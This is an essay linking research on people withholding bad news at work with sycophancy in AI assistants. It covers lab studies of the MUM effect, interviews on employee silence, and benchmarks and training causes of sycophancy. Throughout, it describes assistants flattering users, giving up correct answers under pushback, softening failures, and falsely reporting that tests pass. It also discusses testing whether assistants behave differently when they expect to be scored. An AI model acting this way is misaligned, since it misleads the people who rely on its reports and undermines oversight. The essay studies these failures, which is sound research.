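# Reluctance to Deliver Bad News in Organizations and Sycophancy in AI Assistants

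## Withheld bad news at work and sycophancy in AI assistants

People who have to deliver bad news tend to withhold, soften or delay it, and they seem to do so more when telling someone above them in a hierarchy. Psychologists and management researchers have studied this for more than half a century. AI assistants, meaning chatbots and software agents built on large language models, have a fault that looks similar. They often tell users what they hope to hear, which AI researchers call sycophancy. The fault became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable update to its GPT-4o model.

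Suppose a manager asks an engineer on Wednesday whether the new billing system will ship on Friday. The manager has already promised it to a customer and plainly hopes for a yes. The engineer ran the tests that morning. Eleven failed, and the repairs will take at least a week. The engineer says, "It's tight, but we're getting there."

Suppose the manager asks an AI assistant instead, and its input includes the same test log with the eleven failures. The manager types, "The team has worked very hard. Friday is looking good, isn't it?" The assistant replies that the team has made great progress and is well placed to ship on Friday.

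The manager finds out the bad news on Friday, whether the engineer or the AI assistant withheld it. The engineer may have been thinking about a promotion or dreading the manager's disappointment. The assistant has no promotion to lose, so its answer must have resulted from how its developer trained it or what the manager typed.

Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001), in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, argue that reluctance to pass on bad news can make "runaway" information-systems projects worse. Park, Im and Keil, in *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*, call this reluctance an important contributor to project failure.

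### Terms from the research on people

The "mum" in those titles comes from a 1970 experiment by the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser. The MUM effect (from "keeping mum about undesirable messages") is the finding that people pass on bad news less readily, less fully or later than good news. The person who holds the news is the messenger, and the person for whom it is good or bad is the recipient. Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, defines bad news as information that is new to the recipient, matters to them personally, and is something the messenger expects them to dislike. Because the definition depends on what the messenger expects, an engineer who wrongly believes that the manager will be furious is still holding bad news.

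Employee silence means withholding a concern, or information about a problem, from someone with the power to act on it. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees about matters they had not raised with their superiors, such as a colleague's poor work or a flawed procedure. They noticed that many of these matters would have been bad news for the person hearing them, so research on silence overlaps with research on the MUM effect.

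Voice means raising a concern or suggestion with superiors without being required to. Going to the manager's office unasked on Wednesday morning to raise a concern would count as voice, but answering the manager's question honestly would not. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that nobody will suffer for speaking up or admitting an error, so one unusually brave engineer does not create it.

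### Ways of spoiling a message

The engineer had several ways to avoid saying "no", and the assistant has close equivalents.

| | The engineer | The assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Talks about finished features and leaves out the tests | Summarizes the log without the failures |
| Softening | Says that Friday is "tight" | Calls eleven failures "a few remaining items" |
| Delaying | Tells the manager on Friday morning | Mentions the failures only after a further question |
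| Falsifying | Says that the tests passed | Says that the tests passed |

Delay is the loosest match between workplaces and AI assistants. An assistant replies in seconds, so its delay is better measured by how far into the conversation it gives the bad news. A check for false statements would catch only the falsified reports and would miss the engineer's actual answer.

A messenger can soften the delivery of bad news without changing its content. Dibble, profiled in Hope College's *Bad News Travels … Slowly*, tells doctors that a short pause before a hard diagnosis is fine because it gives the patient a moment to prepare. But Sweeny and Shepperd (2007) warn in *Being the Best Bearer of Bad Tidings* that a messenger who aims to satisfy or comfort the recipient may end up watering down the facts. They cite a survey in which 40% of physicians admitted giving patients inaccurate estimates of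 life expectancy, mostly too optimistic.

A practical test for softened bad news is whether the recipient would do the same thing after hearing it as after hearing the blunt version. "I'm sorry, I know you promised the customer, but we need another week" passes because the manager will now call the customer, while "It's tight" fails. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) draws a similar line for assistants, between social alignment (fitting the user's tone and feelings) and epistemic integrity (keeping the answer faithful to the evidence).

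### What counts as sycophancy

In ancient Athens, a sycophant was someone who made false accusations for personal advantage. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, point out that the word still implies a human motive and that AI researchers have not agreed on what it means for a machine. Sycophancy can be defined without reference to motive, as an assistant's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user believes or wants, beyond what the evidence warrants. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, similarly count agreement as a failure only when the user's claim called for correction, qualification or resistance. If all the tests had passed, "Friday looks good" would have been a correct answer that also pleased the user.

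One reply on its own cannot show a shift, so researchers compare replies. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, give a model a short moral account, such as that of a person who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They write the model's first verdict themselves, "wrong" in some runs and "acceptable" in others, and then vary what the user says next. This lets them measure two things separately:

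- Deference is moving towards a claim that is already in the question. Huang and Cai take the probability of the verdict "wrong" when the user calls the act wrong, subtract the same probability when the user calls it acceptable, halve the difference, and average over both planted verdicts.
- Capitulation is dropping a stated answer after the user objects, though the user has given no new evidence. Here they take the probability that the verdict flips after an objection and subtract the probability that it flips after a neutral remark.

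Without that subtraction, the capitulation figures would be misleading, because a model can flip even when nobody has objected. One early version of OLMo-3 7B, an open model, flipped with an average probability of 0.46 after a neutral remark. In the peanut case, the user's contrary opinion raised another model's probability of flipping, that of Hermes-3, from 0.12 to 0.94. Both measures count flips in either direction, so a model that gives up a wrong verdict scores the same as one that gives up a right one.

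Other tests check for particular kinds of error, the simplest of which is agreeing with a false claim. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the assistant confirms it.

An assistant needs at least two turns to abandon a correct answer. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used a test called SycEval, in which the user rebuts the model's answers to mathematical and medical questions. The rebuttals escalate from a simple denial to an appeal to authority, then a justification, then a citation, and the score counts changes from a correct answer to an incorrect one. Something similar can happen with opinions, where no answer is correct. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) covers cases in which an assistant starts out neutral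 and ends up endorsing the user's view as its own.

An assistant can also praise weak work without changing its position on anything. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes agreement (whether the model adopts the user's position) from praise (how highly it rates that position or its author). Most of the excessive praise in that study was for what users had produced.

Endorsing bad conduct is harder to score because someone has to decide what counts as bad. Yang and colleagues used the ELEPHANT benchmark, which uses verdicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. One part consists of 2,000 posts whose writers the forum judged to be in the wrong, and a model counts as sycophantic if it tells them they did nothing wrong. Another part presents the same dispute from each side, and a model that tells both sides they did nothing wrong is agreeing with whoever is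 speaking.

The remaining form is reporting success that did not happen. An assistant working as an agent might write code, run the tests and report that they all pass when some failed. Much like the engineer, it is then reporting on its own failure. Whether the false report is sycophancy depends on its cause. The agent may have slanted the report towards what the user wanted, but it may also have misread the log, or its training may have rewarded any claim of success.

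### How developers train an assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. This stage doesn't reward the model for pleasing users, though the text includes many examples of people agreeing with their bosses.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect example requests, pair each with a good answer, and train the model to produce similar answers. The people who choose the examples decide what counts as a good reply to a user who is hoping for good news.

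The next stage is preference training, in which raters compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Raters cannot read every answer the model will produce, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The developers then adjust the assistant, step by step, towards answers that the reward model scores highly. A common alternative, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs of answers. Some developers add a further stage in which the reward depends on something a program can check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right.

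In the preference stage, a rater might compare two replies to the Friday question, one that reports eleven failed tests and another that congratulates the team. Raters who open the log will choose the honest reply, but those in a hurry may choose the pleasant one. If enough raters choose the pleasant reply, the reward model will score pleasantness highly, and the assistant will gradually learn to favor it even though nobody asked for it.

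Yang and colleagues dispute this usual explanation for sycophancy. They argue that it places responsibility on users' preferences, even though developers choose the training data at every stage.

### Three superiors instead of one

The engineer's manager hears the news, judges the engineer and sets the goal of shipping on Friday. With an AI assistant, a different party fills each role. The user receives the answer. The rater judges answers, and those judgements determine what training rewards. The developer sets the objective, which includes choosing the data and writing the raters' instructions.

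As a result, the manager has very little power to reward or punish the assistant. A frown on Wednesday can have bad consequences for the engineer, but it doesn't change the assistant's trained settings. The user becomes an evaluator too only if the developer collects users' reactions and trains on them, and the reaction then changes a later version of the model.

Raters differ in how close they are to the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human choices between AI answers. On Chatbot Arena, a public site, people vote between two answers to their own questions, so the user and the rater are the same person. For HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. For Community Alignment, a project designed to study diverse values, annotators in five countries compared four answers at a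 time.

Developers can also replace raters with an automated judge, a language model that scores answers against written criteria. This nearly makes the developer the evaluator too, and the criteria can reward sycophancy without anyone intending it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write criteria for attractive-sounding values, with no mention of sycophancy. The criteria for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

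According to Du and colleagues, another difference is that a human flatterer learns one superior's tastes over time, while an assistant has no settled rank and applies the same general tendencies to everybody. Stored user profiles have made this less true. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement across 14 models rose by about seven percentage points. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The models were adjusting to a particular person, but the users were synthetic, so the size of the effect in ordinary use is uncertain.

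### Candidate causes

Research on people offers at least six explanations for withheld bad news, and each suggests something to look for in assistants. These explanations are hard to separate. In an experiment reported in *It's More Than Self-Presentation* (Dibble, 2017), students imagined having to tell a friend about an exam result. Their fears of being blamed, looking bad and upsetting the friend tended to occur together, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.75.

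- Fear of punishment: the engineer expects blame, a lost promotion or a label such as "troublemaker". The nearest thing in training would be a low score for unwelcome answers.
- Concern for the recipient: the engineer does not want to upset the manager. An assistant could acquire the manner of such concern from considerate text, or from raters who reward warmth.
- A sense of futility: the manager will not move the date whatever anyone says, so why bother? An assistant would need some expectation about what its answer will change.
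- Unclear duty: the engineer assumes that the head of testing will report the delay. Dibble measured how obliged people felt to pass on the news, separately from their fears. An assistant may have instructions to be both supportive and accurate, with no rule for when the two conflict.
- Conformity to the evaluator: the manager judges reports by whether they match what the manager already believes, so matching reports pay. This needs neither fear nor kindness. One of the employees whom Milliken and colleagues interviewed said that those rewarded "are the ones who go along with the plan". A rater who scores answers against a personal opinion would create the same incentive.
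- A learned social norm: new employees pick up what one does not say, often by watching what happened to somebody who said it. A model could absorb such a norm from pretraining text or from the example answers in fine-tuning, before any rater has scored a single reply.

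## Laboratory experiments on people who must deliver bad news

In an office, it is hard to tell why someone kept quiet about bad news. An engineer who fears the manager may also like the manager and doubt that speaking up will change anything. Since 1970, psychologists have tried to separate these reasons in the laboratory by giving a participant news, arranging a meeting with the person it concerns, and changing one circumstance at a time.

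### The call for Glenn Lester

Rosen and Tesser, whose 1970 experiment gave the MUM effect its name, wanted to know whether people withhold bad news simply because it is bad. Earlier experiments had left other explanations open. In 1960 Keith Davis and Edward Jones had participants read a harsh evaluation aloud to the person it described. Participants softened it more when they expected no later chance to meet that person and explain themselves, but they had good reason to worry about the impression they were making. Rosen and Tesser therefore looked for a messenger with no part in the news, no history with the recipient and no obvious reward or penalty for passing it on.

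The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* describes an experiment in which participants believed they had signed up to compare deodorants. While they worked, they heard that a man named Glenn Lester should call home immediately. Some were told that very good news was waiting for him, and others that the news was very bad. The experimenters then left, supposedly to look for Lester, and an actor playing Lester walked in.

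*Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) reports that 35 of the 36 participants told the recipient about the call, but the groups differed in how much else they told him. Nine people in the good-news group gave the full message as soon as he entered, including what kind of news it was, compared with only two in the bad-news group. By the end, 82% of the good-news group had told him what kind of news to expect, but only 26% of the bad-news group had, even after he asked whether they knew anything else about the call. With 36 participants, those percentages work out to 14 of 17 and 5 of 19.

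On a questionnaire, the two groups reported feeling equally responsible for passing the message on, and both were confident that they had understood it. Confusion or an unclear duty is therefore unlikely to explain the withholding. Withholding the news did Lester little harm, since he would learn everything as soon as he telephoned home, whereas the manager waiting for the billing system has no second source.

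Two years later, Tesser, Rosen and Conlee tested whether people dislike talking about unpleasant things in general. Each participant sat in a waiting room with two actors, one of whom was expecting news. Both actors left, a call came with the news, and one actor returned. When it was the other actor who returned, 85% of participants mentioned the call and said whether the news was good or bad. When it was the actor expecting the news, all participants reported good news but only half reported bad news. Participants were willing to talk about bad news, but less willing to tell the person it concerned.

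### Public or private, self or other

In 1987, Charles Bond and Evan Anderson proposed two explanations for the reluctance to deliver bad news. Messengers might keep quiet to spare themselves discomfort at the recipient's distress or guilt at their own better luck. Or they might make a show of reluctance because announcing someone's failure briskly looks heartless. Bond and Anderson wrote that "lest they seem callous and cruel, people keep mum".

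Bond and Anderson tested whether private discomfort makes people slow to deliver bad news. They had participants tell a test-taker the result of what appeared to be an intelligence test, which was either excellent or a failure. Some participants believed that the test-taker could see them, and others believed that they were out of sight. Private discomfort should have delayed reports of failure whether or not participants thought they were visible. But participants who had to report a failure while visible took longest to begin, and the other three groups did not differ reliably from one another. Bond and Anderson concluded that people were displaying reluctance for the benefit of whoever was watching.

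Dibble objected in 2008 that when two people cannot see each other, the messenger is also less likely to come to share the other person's emotions. Hiding the messenger may therefore weaken sympathy as well as remove the audience, and either effect could explain a shorter delay in giving the news.

A study outside the laboratory also counts against the idea that reluctance to deliver bad news is purely a display for others. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* describes an experiment in which researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Finders could return a card or throw it away without the recipient watching, so they had nobody to impress. When the message was important, they returned fewer cards if it was bad for the recipient, except in Madrid. However, the finders may have been making a special effort to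 pass on good news rather than avoiding bad news.

Dibble argued in 2017 that the dispute had mixed up two distinctions. One is whether the reluctance is public or private, meaning whether it depends on how the messenger appears to the recipient. The other is whether it serves the messenger or the recipient. "Self-presentation", the usual name for the display explanation, runs the two together, because a messenger who hesitates in public may be protecting the recipient's dignity as well. The combinations look like this in the case of the engineer:

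| | For the engineer's own sake | For the manager's sake |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Hesitates so as not to look callous | Avoids embarrassing the manager in a meeting |
| Private | Wants to avoid an unpleasant feeling | Does not want the manager to be upset |

Bond and Anderson's "private discomfort" belongs mostly in the lower left cell, because someone who keeps quiet to avoid feeling guilty is acting for a private reason but is not being especially kind.

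Dibble's exam experiment tested both distinctions at once. The students imagined that they had glimpsed a close friend's exam score. The friend needed 75% to graduate on time and had missed the class in which the professor returned the papers. The friend then asked, in person, by text message or by email, whether the student knew the result. In roughly half the versions, the friend had passed.

On a seven-point scale, average reluctance to share the score was 5.44 when the friend had failed and 2.27 when the friend had passed. The channel made no reliable difference. Dibble had reasoned that a public display should produce the most reluctance face to face, where the friend can watch the messenger squirm, and this did not happen. (The analysis left out 51 of the 360 students because they misremembered how the friend had contacted them.)

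Dibble then used a regression to compare how well three fears predicted reluctance. Fear of distressing the friend had a standardized coefficient of 0.79, so students one standard deviation higher on that fear were on average 0.79 standard deviations more reluctant, with the other two fears held constant. The coefficient for fear of blame was 0.12. Fear of making a bad impression had no reliable positive effect. Dibble took this as evidence that the students were mainly concerned for their friends.

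However, 0.79 probably overstates the predictive power of fear of causing distress. The regression pooled students who had good news with students who had bad news, and it did not include the kind of news as a separate predictor. Students had little reason to fear distressing a friend by telling them they had passed, so this fear was more strongly correlated with the kind of news (0.73) than fear of making a bad impression (0.44) or fear of blame (0.34). Some of its predictive power must therefore come from identifying which students had bad news. Comparing the fears only among students whose friend had failed would have been a fairer test.

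Reluctance was also a poor predictor of silence, since many of these students expected to dislike telling their friend but to do it anyway. The kind of news accounted for about half of the variation in how reluctant students felt, but only about a tenth of the variation in how likely they thought they were to tell. Feeling obliged to share the score correlated with the intention to tell (0.62) as strongly as reluctance correlated with the intention not to tell.

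### Why the two designs disagree

Both results may be right, since Bond and Anderson timed what people did, while Dibble asked people how they would feel. A messenger might feel equally uneasy whether or not anyone is watching, but take longer to deliver the news only when someone is. Dibble similarly suggests that the inner reluctance comes from the bad news itself, and that the channel matters later, when the messenger has to communicate.

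The recipients also differed, since Bond and Anderson's messengers reported to strangers, who had nothing else to judge them by, whereas a close friend already knows what the messenger is like. This is a natural explanation, and Dibble had already tested it for the 2008 thesis. Female students scored a bogus "social perception" test taken by a friend or a stranger, then crossed the hall to announce the result. They took longer to begin when the score was low, and about as long with friends as with strangers. Closeness alone therefore does not seem to turn a display into concern, at least as measured by delay.

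Asking people about their motives also poses a problem. Bond and Anderson suspected that participants who explain their own silence want to seem sympathetic. "I was afraid of hurting my friend's feelings" is a more flattering answer than "I was afraid of looking bad", and it is easy to give on a questionnaire. The exam story also favors that answer, because the messenger played no part in the friend's failure and so had little reason to fear blame. The engineer, who may have written the failing code, has more reason to fear it.

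The experiment with real behavior deserves more weight than the imagined one in explaining what slows people down in front of a stranger, but it does not show that display is the main motive everywhere. The postcards suggest that some reluctance remains without an audience, and the students' answers suggest that many people at least experience their reluctance as concern.

### Avoiding bad news or hurrying good news

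All of these comparisons are between bad news and good news, so they don't show whether people avoid sharing bad news or hurry to share good news. Dibble and Timothy Levine added a neutral condition in *Breaking Good and Bad News* (2010). They paired 114 messengers with test-takers, and a computer generated a random score between 10 and 90 that the messenger believed was real. Scores of 64 and above counted as good news, those from 37 to 63 as neutral, and the rest as bad.

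Messengers waited an average of 3.85 seconds before speaking when the score was bad, 2.79 seconds when it was neutral and 2.15 seconds when it was good. They seem to have been both reluctant to give bad news and eager to give good news, with reluctance the larger effect. Bad news was about a second slower than neutral news, and good news about six tenths of a second faster. But messengers rated the neutral scores as somewhat good, at 4.94 on a seven-point scale from bad to good, so the exact split between the two effects is uncertain.

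People may also pause before giving bad news because they need time to find the words. Dibble, Wisner and colleagues (2015), in *Hesitation to Share Bad News*, gave some messengers a script and let others choose their own wording. If composing the message caused the delay, the script should have removed it. Both experiments supported politeness as a cause of the delay, and one also supported message planning.

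Another limitation of these experiments is that the clock stopped at the messenger's first word, so someone who said "Yeah..." and then fell silent counted as having begun. What messengers said next is closer to what an assistant does. In the 2008 experiment with friends and strangers, Dibble found that eleven messengers openly questioned the quality of the test, and all of them were delivering low scores. Messengers with low scores also reported double-checking their marking more often. An engineer might similarly wonder aloud whether the eleven failures are just "flaky tests", and an assistant could raise the same doubt in its summary of the log. The doubt may be reasonable, but raising it only when the result is unwelcome is a bias.

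*Attachment Styles and Communication of Displeasing Truths* lists what people did when they had to tell another participant about a poor score in a game. Some tried to hand the job back to the researcher ("Did the researcher tell you your score?") or wondered whether they were allowed to say. Others gave the score but dismissed the game as unimportant, said that they hadn't finished it either, or expressed doubt they had no grounds for ("you got 3, I think"). Some lied, though the unfounded doubt could mislead the recipient nearly as much.

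### How recipients treat the messenger

Messengers who fear being disliked for delivering bad news may be right. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments on how people see messengers who had no power to change the news. *“Shooting the messenger” is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019) describes several of them. In the first, participants could win $2 depending on whether a number pulled from a hat was odd or even. One research assistant drew the number and handed it to a colleague, who only read it out. Participants who lost rated the colleague as less likeable than those who won did.

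Study 2A rules out the possibility that people who had just lost money disliked the messenger only because they were in a bad mood and thought less of everyone in the room. Participants imagined getting a skin biopsy result with two nurses present, one who gave the result and one who was there to schedule the next appointment. When the biopsy showed cancer, participants liked the first nurse less but thought no worse of the second.

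Study 2B separates the effect from people's dislike of hearing something they disagree with. The distinction matters for assistants because most tests of sycophancy have the user state a claim or object to an answer, so they measure whether the assistant will disagree. A manager who asks "Will it ship on Friday?" may hope it will without having a view on whether it will. If people penalize unwelcome news separately from disagreement, an assistant could learn to correct false claims reliably and still be vague about failed tests.

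John and colleagues trace the dislike of messengers partly to a wish to make sense of chance events. The dislike was stronger when the bad news was unexpected or seemed unfair. Participants who imagined a three-hour flight delay took it worse, and liked the airline employee who announced it less, if another plane had been given their slot. Recipients who want a reason for what happened may decide that the messenger is the reason. In another experiment, participants bet on whether the next day's main *Wall Street Journal* headline would contain an odd or even number of words. Those who lost thought that the researcher who told them had been hoping they would lose.

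MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Simple Way to Make Giving Feedback Easier* gives an office example, in which a colleague who is told that he rambles in meetings may suspect the critic of wanting more time to talk. That suspicion could be correct, because a critic chooses what to criticize, whereas the researcher had no influence over the headline.

In Studies 6A and 6B, John and colleagues varied the messenger's motives separately from the news, because a correlation between dislike and suspicion does not show which causes which. When recipients knew that the messenger meant well, they disliked the messenger less for delivering bad news. The psychology blogger jdt, in *The Bearer of Bad News*, adds that an apology or an expression of empathy was not enough on its own, and recommends making clear that messenger and recipient want the same thing. To follow that advice, the engineer could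 say more than "I'm sorry," for example, "I want this customer to stay with us, and if we ship on Friday, they'll find the bugs before we do."

Most of these studies measured only how much people liked the messenger. One also found that people rated the messenger as less competent, which could matter more to an employee. Researchers would need separate experiments to test whether users rate a candid AI assistant lower in the same way, because users may not think it has any motives.

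### Students with little to lose

Most of the messengers were university students, and most were talking to someone they had just met or imagining a conversation. Recipients had $2 or 50 cents at stake. No messenger could lose a job, a bonus or a promotion, so we learn least from these experiments about fear of punishment, the explanation most people would offer first for the engineer's silence.

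The experiments also include almost no hierarchy. Head and colleagues did include ranks, but the news went down the hierarchy. They had 35 students each play a middle manager who received budget decisions from a vice president and passed them to supervisors by meeting, memo or telephone. The managers chose face-to-face meetings for bad news significantly more often than the other options, and when the news concerned workers' pay they preferred meetings by two to one. The researchers had expected them to use memos to avoid meeting in person when a request had failed.

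These students were explicitly told to pass the news on, unlike Rosen and Tesser's participants. Head and colleagues also cite a 1979 experiment by Cynthia Fisher in which superiors gave feedback faster to poor performers than to good ones. A clear duty and a higher rank may remove much of the delay, though Fisher also found that the ratings could be distorted. These results don't show what happens when the recipient sets the messenger's pay.

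Some evidence comes from people doing real jobs. Dibble cites a 1971 study in which workers at an agency for disabled people took longer to communicate a refusal of aid than an approval. More recently, *Assessor discomfort and failure to fail in clinical performance assessments* asked clinicians about occasions when they had given trainees negative assessments. Of the 22 who answered, 18 said they had emphasized positive things to make the trainee feel better. Only 5 of 23 admitted leaving out some of the weaknesses. The sample is tiny and people may not admit to omissions, but the pattern fits the idea that professional duty does more to stop people from changing a message's content than from softening its tone.

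### What each motive predicts for an assistant

Researchers can use these designs to study AI assistants without settling whether assistants have motives. Each motive would lead people to soften bad news in some situations and not in others, and researchers can look for the same pattern in an assistant's answers.

If an assistant softens bad news because of a display motive, the softening should depend on whether it is observed or rated. To test this, researchers could keep the log with its eleven failures and change only the stated audience. They could tell the assistant in one version that the manager will read and score its reply, and in another that a program will file the reply and nobody is expected to read it. If the assistant reports the failures vaguely when it expects to be scored and plainly when it expects no reader, it is behaving like Bond and Anderson's participants.

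The opposite result, equal softening in both versions, would be harder to interpret because the raters could still be the cause. They may have rewarded soft answers throughout preference training, and the assistant may then give soft answers everywhere, including where no one is watching. Bond and Anderson's participants adjusted to an audience on the spot, but a model can still be affected by an audience it had only in training.

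If assistants soften bad news out of concern for the user, they should soften it more when the user is distressed. To test this, the log and the audience would stay the same, and the manager would either ask a neutral question or add, "I haven't slept in days and I can't take any more bad news." The evidence would be a reply that omitted failures or turned a week's delay into "a little more time"; a gentler tone alone would prove little. This test would not show whether the habit came from pretraining text or from raters. Training otherwise identical models to be more or less warm, and giving each the same log, would show whether warmth itself leads models to give the manager less information.

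## Interviews, surveys and accident records from organizations

Employees, unlike the students in the laboratory experiments, have careers to protect. Researchers have tried to learn what employees hold back by interviewing them, surveying them and studying failed projects. This evidence is weaker than the experiments at showing cause and effect, because researchers did not randomly assign employees to frightening or kind bosses.

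### Forty interviews

Milliken and colleagues recruited their 40 interviewees from part-time MBA classes at a large urban university. All worked full time, in industries such as consulting, financial services and advertising. The researchers asked them whether they felt comfortable talking to their bosses about problems, then asked for a specific occasion when they had felt unable to.

Of the 40, 34 said they had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important. Yet about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up, so the same person may talk freely about most things and keep quiet about a few. Some could discuss a particular task or project but not wider problems in the organization. Someone like that would find it easier to bring up the eleven failed tests than the manager's habit of promising dates without asking.

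The most common forbidden subject was the competence or performance of a colleague or superior, which 37.5% of the interviewees mentioned. Problems with how the organization worked, or ideas for improving it, came next at 35%, followed by pay at 27.5% and disagreement with company policies or decisions at 22.5%. One man at a not-for-profit organization said that staff generally did not tell the project directors about holes in the research process.

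Most people gave more than one reason for their silence:

| Reason | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of a negative label, such as "troublemaker" | 30% | 12 |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% | 11 |
| Futility: speaking up would change nothing | 25% | 10 |
| Fear of retaliation, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% | 9 |
| Concern about upsetting or harming someone else | 20% | 8 |

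Each reason was given by only one more person than the next, so another 40 interviews could easily produce a different order. Still, fear of formal punishment did not dominate. Milliken and colleagues suggest that being labeled a "complainer" can do similar damage more slowly. Coworkers stop trusting the person, leave them out of discussions and stop cooperating, which makes their work harder and eventually hurts their career. The researchers call this part of their account speculative, but one woman in financial services described much of it from experience. An engineer might therefore keep quiet even in a company that has never fired anyone for speaking up.

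Concern for others ranked last here but was the strongest predictor of reluctance in Dibble's exam experiment. The methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast fits the idea that self-protection matters more when people have something to lose.

The figure of 34 out of 40 could be too low or too high. Milliken and colleagues point out that MBA students probably like to think of themselves as people who speak up, which would lead them to underreport the times they stayed silent. But the interviewees volunteered for a study of how people choose to raise problems with their superiors, and people with relevant experiences to describe may have been quicker to sign up. The interviewees were also fairly young, and about a third blamed their silence on their own inexperience or low rank.

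### How silence spreads

Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 said that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. Morrison and Milliken (2000) had already proposed, in *Organizational silence*, that this kind of shared silence starts with managers. In their account, managers dislike criticism, particularly from subordinates. Many also believe, without saying so, that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organization. Such managers keep decisions to themselves, rarely ask for feedback and show annoyance when they get it. Employees talk to one another and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless.

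Employees can exaggerate the danger of speaking up when they discuss it with each other. In *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken imagine an employee who voices dissent and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Colleagues may connect the two events, and as the story spreads, people who never met the employee come to believe that the company punishes dissent, even though the promotion may have gone to a better candidate. Those who keep quiet never find out how the manager would have reacted, so a false belief can last for years. Managers may take the silence for agreement.

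This theory was built from earlier research and would be hard to test as a whole. *Organizational silence and whistle-blowing on IT projects* (2009) supports one part of it, linking a climate of silence to people's willingness to report bad news. The interviews also show people learning to keep quiet, both from their own experience and from what happened to others. One man became cautious after he suggested new ideas at a meeting and received unkind emails in reply. A woman in financial services had suffered nothing herself, but she kept quiet because she knew that a colleague had raised the same matter and that the boss had answered, "you got what you deserved."

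Employees sometimes stay silent without having seen or heard of anyone being punished for speaking up. According to Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, James Detert and Amy Edmondson found that people sometimes hold back more out of "a sense of inappropriateness" than out of fear. One woman Milliken and colleagues interviewed described a consulting firm where young staff did not speak unless spoken to. New employees could follow that rule from their first day without knowing anyone who had broken it.

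### Why futility and fear have different effects

Employees may stay silent about a problem because they think speaking up is futile or because they think it is dangerous. In 2021, Elad Sherf, Michael Parke and Sofya Isaakyan examined whether these two beliefs lead to the same behavior over time. Psych Safety's *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* summarizes their meta-analysis of 162 papers.

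Voice (speaking up) and silence (withholding concerns) were close to independent. The correlation between them was only -0.15, so how often people speak up accounts for about 2% of the variation in how much they withhold. On any single issue a person either speaks up or does not, but over several months someone can do a lot of both. An engineer might send the manager a dozen suggestions about testing tools and never mention that the release dates are impossible.

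Voice and silence also had different predictors. Perceived impact, the belief that speaking up will change something, accounted for 67% of the predicted variation in voice, compared with 28% for psychological safety. For silence, psychological safety accounted for 85% and perceived impact for 11%. These are shares of the variation that the statistical model could predict, so they show which belief matters more, but not how accurately either predicts what one employee will do.

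Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan then followed employees for six months. Beliefs about impact and safety predicted later voice and silence, but not the reverse. This makes it less likely that people keep quiet first and invent a reason afterwards. However, a change of manager could affect both the beliefs and the behavior, and the employees reported on themselves throughout.

A quarter of the interviewees blamed futility for their silence, even though perceived impact predicted silence only weakly. Both findings can hold because the interviewers asked about single issues, where failing to speak up and keeping silent are the same thing. Futility explains well why people make no effort to speak up, since few will write a memo they expect the boss to ignore, but it explains less well why they would hide something from a boss who asks. The engineer in the billing example was asked directly, so fear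 is a more plausible explanation than futility for the answer "It's tight, but we're getting there."

In NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* (2014), Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan identify a feeling of powerlessness as one of the root causes of silence. Employees who feel powerless may believe both that speaking up won't get results and that they have little protection if the boss takes offense.

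### What gets lost on the way up

Employees who do report upward also change what they report. In 1986 Fulk and Mani defined distortion as modifying a message on its way to the receiver. An engineer can withhold or falsify news, but can also change it by gatekeeping or summarizing. Gatekeeping means choosing which news the manager needs, and summarizing might mean reducing a long test log to a sentence. Both are ordinary parts of an engineer's job, so it is hard for a manager to notice when the engineer slants the news this way.

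*Upward communication filtering in the project management environment* (Barndt, 1981) summarizes John Athanassiades's 1973 study of two occupational groups. People with a stronger drive to advance distorted more of what they told their superiors, as did people who felt insecure. People with more autonomy in their work distorted less. Ambitious and insecure employees both depend heavily on their boss's opinion.

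The evidence from other studies is mixed on whether ambitious people report less accurately. William Read found in 1962 that people who wanted to move up communicated less accurately with their superiors, but Barndt cites two later studies whose researchers concluded that ambition mattered little. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) cites a 2013 study in which people with higher career aspirations were more likely to misreport a project's status. The evidence on trust is more consistent. People who trusted their superiors reported more openly or accurately in all four of the studies that Barndt lists, though people may also come to trust a boss because being candid with them has gone well in the past.

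Some information is lost for reasons unrelated to motives. Barndt compares two role-playing studies from the 1970s in which judges had marked the important items in advance. In one study, participants playing subordinates passed on 72% of the important items and 73% of all the information they had, so they did about as well at passing on the important items as they would have by choosing at random. In the other study's two experiments, they passed on 63% and 77% of the important items.

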